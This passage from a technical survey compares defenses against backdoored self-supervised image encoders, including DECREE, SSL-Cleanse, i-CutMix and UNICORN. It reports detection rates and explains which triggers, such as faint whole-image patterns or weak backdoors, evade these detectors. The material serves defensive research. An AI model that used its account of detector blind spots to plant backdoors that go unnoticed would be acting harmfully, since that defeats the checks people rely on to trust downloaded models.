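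*Backdoored Sample Cleansing for Unlabeled Datasets via Bootstrapped Dual Set Purification* (2025) addresses unlabeled data. Chen and colleagues cite this method in *DEFUSE* but do not include it in their comparison of defenses.

### Looking for unusual neighborhoods

Local-density detection doesn't require images known to be clean, because it compares suspect images only with one another. Huang and colleagues (2025) developed it for image-text training in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. It assumes that a poisoned image's embedding lies in a sparser neighborhood than the embeddings around it. Suppose an image's tenth-nearest neighbor is at distance 0.6, while its neighbors typically have theirs at distance 0.2. The ratio is 3, which suggests an outlier, since an ordinary image would have a ratio near 1.

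Chen and colleagues tested the method on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which in such a test is about 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The method scored 0.96 against an attack that adds triggered images with false captions to CLIP's training data. It scored only 0.52 against SSL-Backdoor, 0.47 against CTRL and 0.51 against BLTO, which optimizes its trigger for contrastive training.

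Scores this close to 0.5 suggest that local density carries almost no information about these attacks, so flagging dense neighborhoods instead of sparse ones would probably not help either. If poisoned images reliably had denser neighborhoods, the original method would score well below 0.5. Li and colleagues found that triggered images lie close together, but these images may form a tight group overall while each still has ordinary spacing relative to its nearest neighbors.

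Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the density property not holding for encoders trained on images alone. That can't be the full explanation, because they tested CTRL on a CLIP encoder, which is trained on text as well as images. The type of attack seems to matter at least as much as the type of encoder.

Local-density detection also failed as a training filter for SSL-Backdoor. It found 8.5 percent of the poisoned images in the filtering test where PatchSearch did poorly, while random removal would find 10 percent. But against the false-caption attack on CLIP, it found 93.8 percent, and the ASR fell from 95.2 to 2.1 percent.

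### Pasting in pieces of other pictures

i-CutMix suppresses a backdoor without identifying any poisoned images. It changes the training pictures on the assumption that an encoder learns the trigger because it relies too heavily on small regions. For each picture, it pastes in a random crop from another picture. If the result is 70 percent dog photograph and 30 percent ship photograph, the training program combines the losses in the same proportions:

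$$\ell=0.7\,\ell_{\text{dog}}+0.3\,\ell_{\text{ship}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ is the loss for matching the composite with another view of the dog photograph, and $\ell_{\text{ship}}$ is the loss for matching it with the ship photograph. The method doesn't need labels or clean data.

Tejankar and colleagues tested which parts of i-CutMix matter, using a MoCo v3 vision transformer with "Rottweiler" as the target and 0.5 percent of the images poisoned.

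| Change to the training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted crops, without the weighted loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
| Black boxes | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Boxes of random noise | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

Black boxes barely weakened the attack, even though they can cover the trigger by chance just as pasted crops can. Hiding the trigger some of the time is therefore not enough, and the pasted crops had to contain real content from another image. The weighted loss increased clean accuracy by four points but left more of the backdoor intact, so someone mainly concerned with security might omit it. That result comes from a single target, though.

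Tejankar and colleagues suggest that the crops pasted by i-CutMix force the encoder to consider the whole picture. A composite contains a small region from a different photograph, so an encoder that relied on one striking detail would often match it incorrectly. They tested this on encoders trained on clean data by measuring how strongly ordinary patches could move other images to a new cluster. i-CutMix reduced this effect, summed over all classes, by 71.3 percent for BYOL and 45.4 percent for MoCo v3. Since these encoders had no backdoor, the results support the idea that i-CutMix makes small regions less influential in general.

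The attack depends on the trigger appearing only with the target class. i-CutMix may also weaken the attack by breaking this association. When a crop from a poisoned picture includes the trigger, i-CutMix pastes it onto a picture that usually belongs to another class. Black boxes and noise wouldn't have this effect either.

i-CutMix doesn't remove the backdoor completely. The table shows the ASR averaged over ten targets, with PatchSearch for comparison.

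| Encoder and share poisoned | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

For MoCo v3 with 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, i-CutMix alone left 242 false positives on average, and adding PatchSearch reduced that to 19. A clean encoder trained with i-CutMix had 15. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 64.5 percent with PatchSearch alone to 74.2 percent with both. Most of that gain comes from i-CutMix making the encoder better and less affected by a patch, since a clean encoder trained with i-CutMix reached 74.4 percent.

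A defender who uses i-CutMix alone doesn't find out whether the dataset was poisoned, or by whom. The method may also be less effective against CTRL, because CTRL's trigger covers the whole image and much of it remains in a composite. Disturbing certain frequencies in every training image would disrupt the trigger more directly and wouldn't require clean data, but the defender would have to choose the frequencies without knowing the trigger.

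### Changing the crops

Random cropping helps the encoder link a trigger patch to the target class, so a defender might change how the training program crops images. Because turning cropping off lowers clean accuracy too much, Zhang and colleagues propose localized cropping, which takes the second view from an area around the first. The two views are then more likely to show the same content, so fewer pairs have the object in one view and the trigger in the other. This weakens the attack but also makes the encoder less useful, because it learns less from matching views that look alike.

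Neither change requires clean data, but they offer little protection against a trigger that covers the whole image. Attackers can also plan for random cropping. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen et al. calculate the best layout for their poisoned images based on how random crops fall. Changing the cropping rule would disturb that calculation, but an attacker who knew the new rule might be able to redo it.

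### Reconstructing pictures instead of matching views

A defender can also choose a pretraining method that doesn't match views. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of each image and trains an encoder and a decoder together to restore the missing pixels. Saha and colleagues reported that MAE, like Jigsaw and RotNet, resisted their attack.

Tejankar and colleagues compared a backdoored MAE encoder with a MoCo v3 encoder they had trained on poisoned data using PatchSearch and i-CutMix. They fine-tuned each encoder on 1 or 10 percent of the labeled data and averaged the results over four targets.

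| Encoder and share of labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, undefended, 1% | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 |
| MoCo v3, defended, 1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 17 |
| MAE, undefended, 10% | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 |
| MoCo v3, defended, 10% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 11 |

With few labels, the defended MoCo v3 encoder was clearly better than MAE. Some of this gap is unrelated to poisoning. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the officially released ImageNet encoders on 1 percent of the labels, MoCo v3 reached 64.5 percent accuracy and MAE 51.5 percent. With all the labels, MAE was slightly ahead.

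MAE's loss of accuracy on triggered images also overstates the backdoor's effect. With 1 percent of the labels, the trigger caused about 600 additional errors among 5,000 test images but only about 80 additional false positives for the target class. Most of the errors went to other classes, perhaps because the patch covered part of the picture or interfered with how the encoder processed the rest. The experiment did not include a clean MAE encoder, which would have measured that effect, or an MAE encoder trained on filtered data. It therefore shows that defending a contrastive encoder can work better than relying on MAE's natural resistance, but it does not show that MAE is easier to backdoor.

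Pan and colleagues' results give a stronger reason not to rely on MAE. On ImageNet-100, CTRL had a higher ASR with MAE (30.7 percent) than with SimCLR (25.0 percent) or MoCo v3 (23.6 percent), although the colored square produced fewer false positives with MAE (68) than with the three contrastive methods (119 to 263). On CIFAR-10, MAE was the most resistant of the four methods to CTRL, with an ASR of 15.9 percent. The ImageNet-100 result may be due to some of CTRL's pattern staying visible however much of the picture MAE hides. If the pattern appears only on dogs, it can help the network guess that the missing pixels show a dog, and training then encourages the encoder to associate the two. Filtering still worked in this case, with ASSET finding 98.8 percent of the CTRL images using the MAE encoder and the ASR falling to 1.7 percent after retraining.

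## Testing an encoder with one recovered trigger: DECREE

Someone who downloads a finished encoder usually can't filter its training images and has to test the encoder itself. Feng and colleagues developed DECREE to do this without labels or a downstream classifier. Its premise is that a backdoored encoder has a dense region, a small part of the embedding space into which a small trigger pushes every image. A clean encoder should have no such region, so only a large pattern could give unrelated images nearly the same embedding.

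### The dense region

The main evidence for this premise is that the embeddings of triggered CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. These values correspond to angles of about 8 and 73 degrees. When Feng and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the triggered images in the backdoored encoder formed one tight group surrounded by the clusters of clean images. In the clean encoder, the triggered images stayed separated by class.

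Liu and Zhang observed a similar contrast in encoders for vision-language models. A subtle change to the images was enough to concentrate a backdoored encoder's outputs, but a clean encoder needed a much larger change.

A defender doesn't know the trigger and can't measure its effect directly, so DECREE searches for a pattern that has the same effect. Neural Cleanse runs a similar search once for each label. An encoder has no labels, but if its backdoor maps all triggered images to the same place in embedding space, the defender can search for a pattern that brings the embeddings together without knowing where that place is.

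### Searching for the smallest trigger

As in Neural Cleanse, a candidate trigger consists of a pattern *t* and a mask *a*, which sets the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives $x'=(1-a)\cdot x+a\cdot t$.

The paper's equation defines the mask as the share of each pixel that stays unchanged, but the search minimizes the mask, which taken literally would favor replacing the whole picture. Defining the mask as the replaced share makes the two formulas agree. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) also measure the replaced share in their version of DECREE, which flagged none of the ten clean models they tested.

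The search starts with a random mask and pattern, stamps them on a batch of *N* images and computes the average similarity of the resulting embeddings:

$$S(a,t)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\right)$$

It then adjusts the mask and pattern to solve

$$\min_{a,t}\ \|a\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(a,t)>0.99$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but the defender needs access to them to compute the gradients that guide the search. The average includes each image paired with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. In a batch of 128 images, these pairs make up less than 1 percent of the total, so different images still need an average similarity of about 0.99.

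A solution always exists, even for a clean encoder. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the pattern replaces every picture completely, so all the embeddings are identical. The test therefore depends on how small the trigger can be. DECREE divides the size of the recovered mask by the largest norm that an input image can have:

$$R=\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|x_{\max}\|_1}$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $x_{\max}$ is a completely white image. DECREE flags the encoder as backdoored if *R* is below 0.1.

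A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. With one mask value per pixel, if the smallest trigger fully replaces 50 pixels, the ratio is 50/1,024, or about 0.05, and DECREE flags the encoder. If it replaces 143 pixels, the ratio is about 0.14 and the encoder passes. Blending 100 pixels equally with the trigger also counts as replacing 50. Feng and colleagues count each pixel three times, once per color channel, in both the mask and the white image, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

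The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 102 pixels, or roughly a 10 × 10 square. DECREE can still detect larger triggers, because the trigger it recovers is often smaller than the real one. A white square 14 pixels wide covers 19 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, but the search recovered triggers with an average ratio of 0.049. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. They consider triggers covering more than 20 percent of a picture too conspicuous for an attacker to use.

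The trigger's color made more difference than its size. For squares 10 pixels wide, the average ratio was 0.037 for white, 0.081 for purple and 0.082 for green. The purple and green ratios were still below the threshold, but not by much.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Most of the backdoored encoders were made with BadEncoder's method, using an image of a traffic sign, a digit or a truck as the target. For 36 CLIP encoders, the target was a set of captions such as "a photo of a truck".

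| Pretraining data and type of target | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image | 2 of 75 | 0 of 225 |
| ImageNet, image | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs, image | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs, captions | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

DECREE's accuracy was 99.1 percent for targets from GTSRB and STL-10 and 97.7 percent for targets from SVHN. Each figure was calculated over 111 backdoored encoders and the same 111 clean ones. All three misses involved captions with the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that an attack with several captions has several target embeddings, so the embeddings of triggered images are less concentrated. That can't be the full explanation, because the attacks with "priority" and "truck" used the same caption templates and DECREE missed none of them.

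Three quarters of the encoders in the experiment had backdoors, so the accuracy figures understate how much the two false alarms matter. Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded encoders, ten of them backdoored. If DECREE catches all ten and wrongly flags 2 in every 111 clean ones, it will raise about 18 false alarms. Most of the flagged encoders would be clean, so the company should investigate them further before discarding them.

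DECREE scanned each CIFAR-10 encoder in 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 3 to 10 minutes and also need a trained downstream classifier. DECREE is faster because it recovers one trigger per encoder instead of checking every label.

However, the experiment included only strong backdoors. Feng and colleagues kept an encoder with an image target only if the attack success rate (ASR) on the intended task was at least 99 percent. For the caption attack, which they reimplemented because the original code wasn't public, they kept encoders with a z-score above 2.5 on a measure of how strongly an encoder is backdoored. We can therefore infer little from the accuracy figures about how well DECREE detects weaker backdoors, including those that data poisoning often produces.

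### Testing without the pretraining data

The search needs images to stamp the trigger on. In the standard setup, the defender has 1,000 images from the pretraining set, but far fewer may be enough. In a test on CIFAR-10 encoders, the average ratio was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50.

If the pretraining data are unavailable, the defender can use a shadow dataset from another source. Feng and colleagues argue that the choice of images matters little, because the attack depends on a strong link between the trigger and the target embedding and has to work on pictures from many sources. When they scanned CIFAR-10 encoders using STL-10 images, the ratios still clearly separated clean from backdoored encoders. The CLIP scans in the table also did not use the original training data, which OpenAI has not published.

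*BackdoorIDS* (2026) criticizes DECREE for relying on training data and considers it unsuitable for third-party encoders. These tests contradict that criticism, at least for strong backdoors, but they are not very demanding because STL-10 shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10.

A shadow dataset also has to be varied. If it contained only near-identical pictures, their embeddings would be similar even without a trigger, and a clean encoder might need only a tiny pattern to reach 0.99. A defender can check for this before starting the search by computing the average similarity, which was about 0.2 for the CIFAR-10 images.

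### Weak backdoors

DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor in a test by Feng and colleagues, with a ratio of about 0.23. SSL-Backdoor uses a small colored patch, the kind of trigger DECREE should find most easily. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the backdoor's low attack success rate, which was below 10 percent in this test.

A simple calculation shows why a low ASR causes trouble. Suppose a trigger sends a share *q* of all images to exactly the same point, while all other pairs of images keep an average similarity of 0.25. In a large batch, the average similarity is then

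$$S=q^2+0.25\,(1-q^2)$$

If the trigger moves half of the images, *S* is 0.44. If it moves 99 percent of them, *S* is 0.985, still just short of the required 0.99. Real images don't divide neatly into moved and unmoved, but DECREE needs a pattern that works on almost every image. If the attacker's trigger doesn't work on that many, the search has to enlarge the pattern until it also moves the remaining images, and the pattern can end up as large as one found for a clean encoder.

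A higher threshold wouldn't solve this problem. In the examples Feng and colleagues show, clean encoders had ratios between 0.11 and 0.19, so a threshold high enough to catch SSL-Backdoor at 0.23 would flag all of them too.

A high ASR doesn't guarantee a dense region, since triggered embeddings only have to fall on the target class's side of the classifier's boundary. An attacker who trains the encoder can spread them out.

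Data poisoning can also create backdoors strong enough to detect. DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch trigger and usually has a much higher ASR than SSL-Backdoor. The ratio was about 0.08, close to the threshold, so DECREE might have missed a slightly weaker version.

Chen and colleagues report much worse results for DECREE in *DEFUSE*, where they used it to decide whether individual images carry a trigger. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.95 on an attack that poisons CLIP's image-caption pairs, but 0.48 on BadEncoder, no better than random guessing. The BadEncoder score doesn't contradict the near-perfect detection of BadEncoder in the original experiment, which tested whole encoders. The BadEncoder backdoor was also weaker in *DEFUSE*, with an ASR of 84.1 percent, too low to meet the original experiment's selection rule.

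### Triggers that cover the whole image

DECREE also missed CTRL, again with a ratio of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues explain that they designed the method for patches, while CTRL's faint pattern covers the whole picture. Li and colleagues found that triggered images lie closer together than the images of any clean class, so CTRL seems to create some crowding. DECREE may have missed it partly because of how it measures a trigger's size.

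A strong change in a few pixels needs a smaller mask than a faint change in all of them. For a pixel with a value of 0.5, a mask value of 0.1 raises the pixel by at most 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, because the brightest color a pattern can have is 1. If every pixel needs a change this large, the ratio is already 0.1 and the encoder passes, although the change is faint. The mask also can't add exactly the same pattern to every picture, because the effect of blending depends on each pixel's original value.

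CTRL's results show that a self-supervised encoder can link some whole-image triggers to the target without labels, but Feng and colleagues tested two others that failed. One was WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and the other was a method that generates a different faint pattern for each image. With BadEncoder's training procedure, both had an ASR of about 10 percent on STL-10, which is chance level for ten classes. These results led Feng and colleagues to doubt that whole-image attacks work on self-supervised encoders. They suggest that the encoder can't link such subtle triggers to the target without labels.

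WaNet can also work well on encoders that learn from captions. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, planted backdoors in two sizes of CLIP by further training them on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They tested a patch of random noise, WaNet and "Blended", which mixes 20 percent noise into the whole picture. They then ran DECREE on each model.

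| Encoder and trigger | ASR | DECREE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, clean | 0% | 0.147 |
| Smaller CLIP, patch | 84.5% | 0.021 |
| Smaller CLIP, Blended | 99.7% | 0.045 |
| Smaller CLIP, WaNet | 93.1% | 0.092 |
| Larger CLIP, clean | 0% | 0.301 |
| Larger CLIP, patch | 99.9% | 0.019 |
| Larger CLIP, Blended | 99.9% | 0.036 |
| Larger CLIP, WaNet | 99.8% | 0.044 |

All six backdoored models had ratios below the threshold, so a whole-image trigger doesn't always escape detection. Reproducing the Blended trigger exactly would take a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel and give a ratio of 0.2, so the search must have found a smaller pattern with a similar effect on the embeddings. This can happen if the encoder reacts to only part of the trigger, as it seems to with large white squares.

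The patch result for the smaller model also shows that DECREE can detect some backdoors with an ASR below 99 percent. The attack put its patch at a random position in each picture, and some positions may have worked better than others. DECREE can choose the best position and pattern, so the recovered trigger may work on more images than the attacker's patch.

These results suggest that a backdoor's strength affects whether DECREE detects it at least as much as whether its trigger is a patch. CTRL's ASR in the tests by Li and colleagues was usually well below that of Blended and WaNet here, which may have contributed to DECREE's failure to detect it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CLIP also learns from captions and Abdelraheem and colleagues tested only one model for each combination.

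Other faint triggers do evade DECREE. *IPBA* (2025) and *DSBA* (2026) both describe attacks whose triggers all had ratios above 0.1. DECREE can also miss patch triggers. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it misses BadCLIP, which in their experiments used a patch optimized for the target.

A single threshold also doesn't suit every encoder. The larger clean CLIP model's ratio was twice the smaller one's, so a ratio of 0.12 would be close to normal for the smaller model but suspiciously low for the larger. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore compare each suspect model with a clean one of the same architecture, which a defender may not have. They describe the backdoored models' triggers as an order of magnitude smaller, but that overstates the difference for the smaller model, where WaNet's recovered trigger was 63 percent as large as the clean model's.

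## Recovering one trigger for each cluster: SSL-Cleanse

DECREE looks for one pattern that gives almost all images the same embedding, so it tends to miss weaker backdoors such as SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse to find these. It groups unlabeled images into clusters by their embeddings, then, for each cluster, searches for the smallest trigger that moves other images toward it. If one cluster's trigger is much smaller than the others, SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder.

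SSL-Cleanse assumes that clusters can stand in for classes and that the target's cluster is unusually easy to reach. Chen and colleagues note that several recent methods use clusters as pseudo-labels and then apply detectors made for labeled classifiers. The detector in SSL-Cleanse is essentially Neural Cleanse.

SSL-Cleanse compares each cluster with the others in the same encoder, so it doesn't require a different setting for an encoder that needs large triggers in general. This is an advantage over DECREE's fixed threshold, which doesn't suit every encoder.

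### Choosing the number of clusters

The defender must tell k-means how many clusters to make. SSL-Cleanse chooses this number, *K*, with the silhouette score. For an image *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its mean distance to the other images in its cluster. Let *b*(*i*) be its mean distance to the images of another cluster, taking whichever cluster gives the smallest value. The image's score is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

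If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.6, and the image probably belongs in the other cluster. The average score over all images measures how well a given *K* separates the data.

The program computes this average for many values of *K* and looks for the first "elbow", where the curve stops rising steeply. Without smoothing, Zheng and colleagues found the first elbow at 20 clusters on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. A small bump in the curve can look like an elbow, so they average the scores of neighboring values of *K* in a sliding window, which moved the first elbow to 100.

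Suppose the scores for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 clusters are 0.10, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45. The score drops after 20 clusters, so a simple search might stop there. Averaging each score with its two neighbors gives 0.22 at 20 clusters, 0.32 at 30 and 0.37 at 40. These averages rise steadily, so the search continues past 20.

The match with 100 is encouraging, but ImageNet-100 has a known number of classes. A collection of web images may not have one correct number of clusters. Its dogs could form one cluster or dozens for different breeds, and the attacker's target could be dogs in general or a single breed.

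### Two searches for each cluster

For each cluster *i*, the program takes an image $x_i$ from the cluster and searches for a trigger that gives other images an embedding similar to that of $x_i$. As in Neural Cleanse, the trigger consists of a mask $m_i$ and a pattern $\Delta_i$, and $x'$ is an image *x* with the trigger stamped on it.

SSL-Cleanse runs this search twice, once for a small patch and once for a faint pattern that may cover the whole picture. In simplified form, the two losses are

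$$\ell_{\text{patch}}=-\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x'),f(x_i)\right)+\lambda\|m_i\|$$

$$\ell_{\text{faint}}=-\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x'),f(x_i)\right)+\lambda\|m_i\cdot\Delta_i\|$$

The first term in each objective falls as the triggered image's embedding gets closer to $x_i$'s embedding. The second term penalizes the trigger's area in the patch search and its strength in the other. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the first term.

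Suppose one trigger changes 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by 0.5 each, while another changes every pixel by 0.02. The first covers about one-twentieth of the area of the second, but its strength, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is 3.5, compared with 0.64 for the second. A search that penalizes area would therefore overlook the fainter second trigger, which is one reason DECREE and Neural Cleanse have trouble with CTRL.

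The program then applies Neural Cleanse's outlier test to the recovered trigger sizes. It flags the encoder if any trigger is smaller than the median and has an anomaly index above 2. Detection therefore requires the backdoor to make its cluster clearly easier to reach than the others, but the trigger doesn't have to work on almost every image or be below a fixed size.

With 100 clusters, SSL-Cleanse has to run 200 searches, while DECREE runs one. Neural Cleanse also gets slower as the number of labels grows, and Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason it is poorly suited to self-supervised encoders.

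### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders pretrained with BYOL, SimCLR or MoCo v2, half of them backdoored. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3 percent correctly overall. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent in the tests with SSL-Backdoor and 84.2 percent with CTRL.

They report that DECREE's accuracy on these attacks is near 50 percent. In a test where half the encoders are clean, a detector that labels every encoder clean also scores 50 percent. DECREE's low accuracy is consistent with the results from Feng and colleagues, in which it missed both attacks.

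The comparison covers only data poisoning. DECREE was almost always right on encoders made with BadEncoder. A defender who doesn't know how an encoder was attacked therefore has good reason to run both detectors, although doing so would combine their false alarms.

SSL-Cleanse detected CTRL slightly more often than the colored patch, so the clustering approach can also work against a whole-image trigger. The search for faint patterns probably helped. CTRL also tends to produce a stronger backdoor than SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10, which may have made its target cluster easier to spot.

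### How often an alarm is right

In its best setting, SSL-Cleanse flagged 46 of 50 backdoored encoders and 8 of 50 clean ones, so 85 percent of the encoders it flagged had backdoors. That figure depends on half the tested encoders having backdoors, which would be a very high share among public downloads.

Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 encoders are backdoored, as in the DECREE example. The table shows how many encoders would fall into each group on average if the rates from the best setting held.

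| Encoders | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 990 clean | 158.4 | 831.6 |

Only 9.2 of 167.6 alarms, about 5 percent, would be correct. DECREE would raise about 18 false alarms instead of 158, but it would miss many of the weak backdoors that SSL-Cleanse finds.

A pass is more informative here. About 832 encoders would pass, and on average fewer than one of them would be backdoored, so passing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. SSL-Cleanse could therefore help decide which encoders need a closer look, if the defender has a slower, more accurate check for the 168 it flags.

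How likely an alarm on a single encoder is to be right depends on how suspicious the encoder already was. A backdoored encoder is 5.75 times as likely to trigger an alarm as a clean one (92 percent against 16 percent), so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the probability of a backdoor was already above about 15 percent. Someone who downloads an encoder from an unknown account might start with that much suspicion, but someone who gets it from the developer's official page probably wouldn't.

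These calculations use the best result, and even that has a wide margin of error. Eight false alarms among 50 clean encoders are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 8 to 29 percent.

### Why the outlier rule should raise more alarms

The outlier test has a problem that grows with the number of clusters. If trigger sizes follow a normal distribution, each has a 2.3 percent chance of being more than 2 standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one of *K* independent sizes is that small is

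$$1-(1-0.023)^K$$

The chance of flagging a clean encoder would be about 21 percent with 10 clusters, 37 percent with 20, and 90 percent with 100. Checking two kinds of trigger for each cluster would raise the 100-cluster figure to about 99 percent if the results were independent.

SSL-Cleanse can't have had such a high false alarm rate throughout the experiment, because a detector that flags 90 percent of clean encoders can't exceed 55 percent accuracy when half the encoders are clean. The false alarm rate of 16 percent in the best setting is close to what the formula predicts for 10 clusters. For 100 clusters, the formula gives that rate only with a cutoff of about 2.9 instead of 2.

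The sizes may not follow a normal distribution. A trigger can't be smaller than zero, so its index can't exceed

$$\frac{\text{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD is again the median absolute deviation. If the median size is 50 and the MAD is 20, even a trigger of size zero scores only 1.7. In general, no trigger can be flagged once the MAD is more than about a third of the median. Widely varying trigger sizes would thus keep false alarms low, but they would also hide a real backdoor.

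The trigger sizes are probably not independent either. Clusters of similar animals are likely to need similar triggers, so 100 clusters may behave more like a few dozen separate tests. This would reduce false alarms without making a real outlier harder to see.

Some clean encoders have clusters that are easy to reach, like the one that Tejankar and colleagues' chime patch moved most test images into. An outlier test can't tell such a natural shortcut from a planted one. A defender could look at the recovered trigger, since a planted patch may look different from part of a chime, but this is less likely to work if the trigger is a faint pattern.

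Adjusting the cutoff to the number of clusters would be an obvious improvement. For 100 independent, normally distributed sizes, the cutoff would have to be about 3.7 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 percent. A higher cutoff would miss more weak backdoors. Someone with several clean encoders of the same type could instead set the cutoff from the indices those encoders produce, without assuming a distribution.

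### When the clusters don't match the target

Merging several classes into one cluster can hide the attacker's target class. With 20 clusters on ImageNet-100, each cluster holds five classes on average. If one of them is the target, a random image from the cluster has about a one in five chance of showing it. The attacker's trigger might give a ship the embedding of a Rottweiler, while the search looks for a trigger that matches a different animal in the same cluster. The search may then need a larger pattern, so the cluster no longer stands out.

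Splitting the target class across several clusters does less harm. If its images form five of 100 clusters, the attacker's trigger makes all five easy to reach, and the other 95 still determine the median. The test would fail only if about half the clusters were easy to reach. Choosing too many clusters is therefore safer than choosing too few, although more clusters also raise the chance of a false alarm.

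The worst case is a target that doesn't appear in the defender's images. In Feng and colleagues' digit-one attack on a CIFAR-10 encoder, all triggered images would have nearly the same embedding, which DECREE can detect. But CIFAR-10 has no digit class, so there might be no cluster close to that embedding. SSL-Cleanse might miss the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse and ABS did on tasks without digits.

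The main experiment doesn't test this case, because SSL-Backdoor and CTRL both put the trigger on pretraining images of the target class, so a defender with a varied sample of the pretraining data will usually have some pictures of the target. Zheng and colleagues also found that detection was more accurate with a larger sample of the data. With 1,000 images and 100 clusters, each cluster has only ten images on average, so a rare class may not get its own cluster.

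Images from another source may not form the right clusters either. *BackdoorIDS* criticizes defenses that use auxiliary images because their success depends heavily on how closely those images match the pretraining data. This objection is stronger against SSL-Cleanse than against DECREE, which only needs varied images to put a trigger on and doesn't need to find the target among them.

Triggers that change from one image to the next cause a different problem. *GhostEncoder* (2023) describes an attack with such a trigger, spread faintly over the whole picture, and argues that SSL-Cleanse can't handle it directly. Running the defense, including its removal step, on the backdoored encoder reduced accuracy on clean images to 24 percent. The search may have recovered a pattern unrelated to the attacker's trigger, and training the encoder to ignore that pattern may have damaged it. SSL-Cleanse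 later succeeded against CTRL, which partly answers the objection, but CTRL adds the same pattern to every image, so its trigger is much easier to recover with a single mask and pattern.

### Choosing the candidate targets by hand

A defender can also supply pictures of the classes an attacker might target, instead of relying on clusters. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, use this approach to extend a trigger search for labeled classifiers to encoders. UNICORN can look for patches, photo filters, warping and other kinds of change. It assumes that each of these becomes a simple mask and pattern once the image is transformed in the right way:

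$$x'=\phi^{-1}\left((1-m)\cdot\phi(x)+m\cdot t\right)$$

Here φ transforms the image, $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into a picture, *m* is the mask and *t* is the pattern. For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the image unchanged. The right transformation isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

A search this flexible could easily change the whole picture, so UNICORN limits it. By default, the mask can cover at most 10 percent of the transformed image, and the result must look similar to the original. The trigger must also activate a small part of the network that produces the target prediction regardless of what else is in the picture. In a test on CIFAR-10 classifiers, dropping this last requirement lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94 to 65 percent.

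On labeled classifiers, UNICORN reports a backdoor if a recovered trigger sends more than 90 percent of images to one label. It detected 19 of 20 classifiers with a patch trigger, all 20 with a photo filter and 18 of 20 with WaNet's warping. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8, respectively. In each test, both methods wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean classifiers. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

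An encoder has no labels, so UNICORN takes one reference image for each candidate target and searches for a trigger that gives other images a similar embedding. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 encoders backdoored with BadEncoder's white square, then tested the recovered triggers on STL-10 classifiers.

| Target | ASR, attacker's trigger | ASR, recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.9% | 99.9% |
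| Truck | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Horse | 94.9% | 91.4% |

The recovered triggers worked almost as well as the originals, and the example shown was a similar patch in the same corner. But the experiment only tested recovering a known kind of trigger, a strong patch, when the target was known. It included no clean encoders, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate. UNICORN's main advantage, its ability to find filters and warping, remains untested on encoders. The 90 percent rule would also be unsuitable for SSL-Backdoor unless the search found a trigger much stronger than the attacker's.

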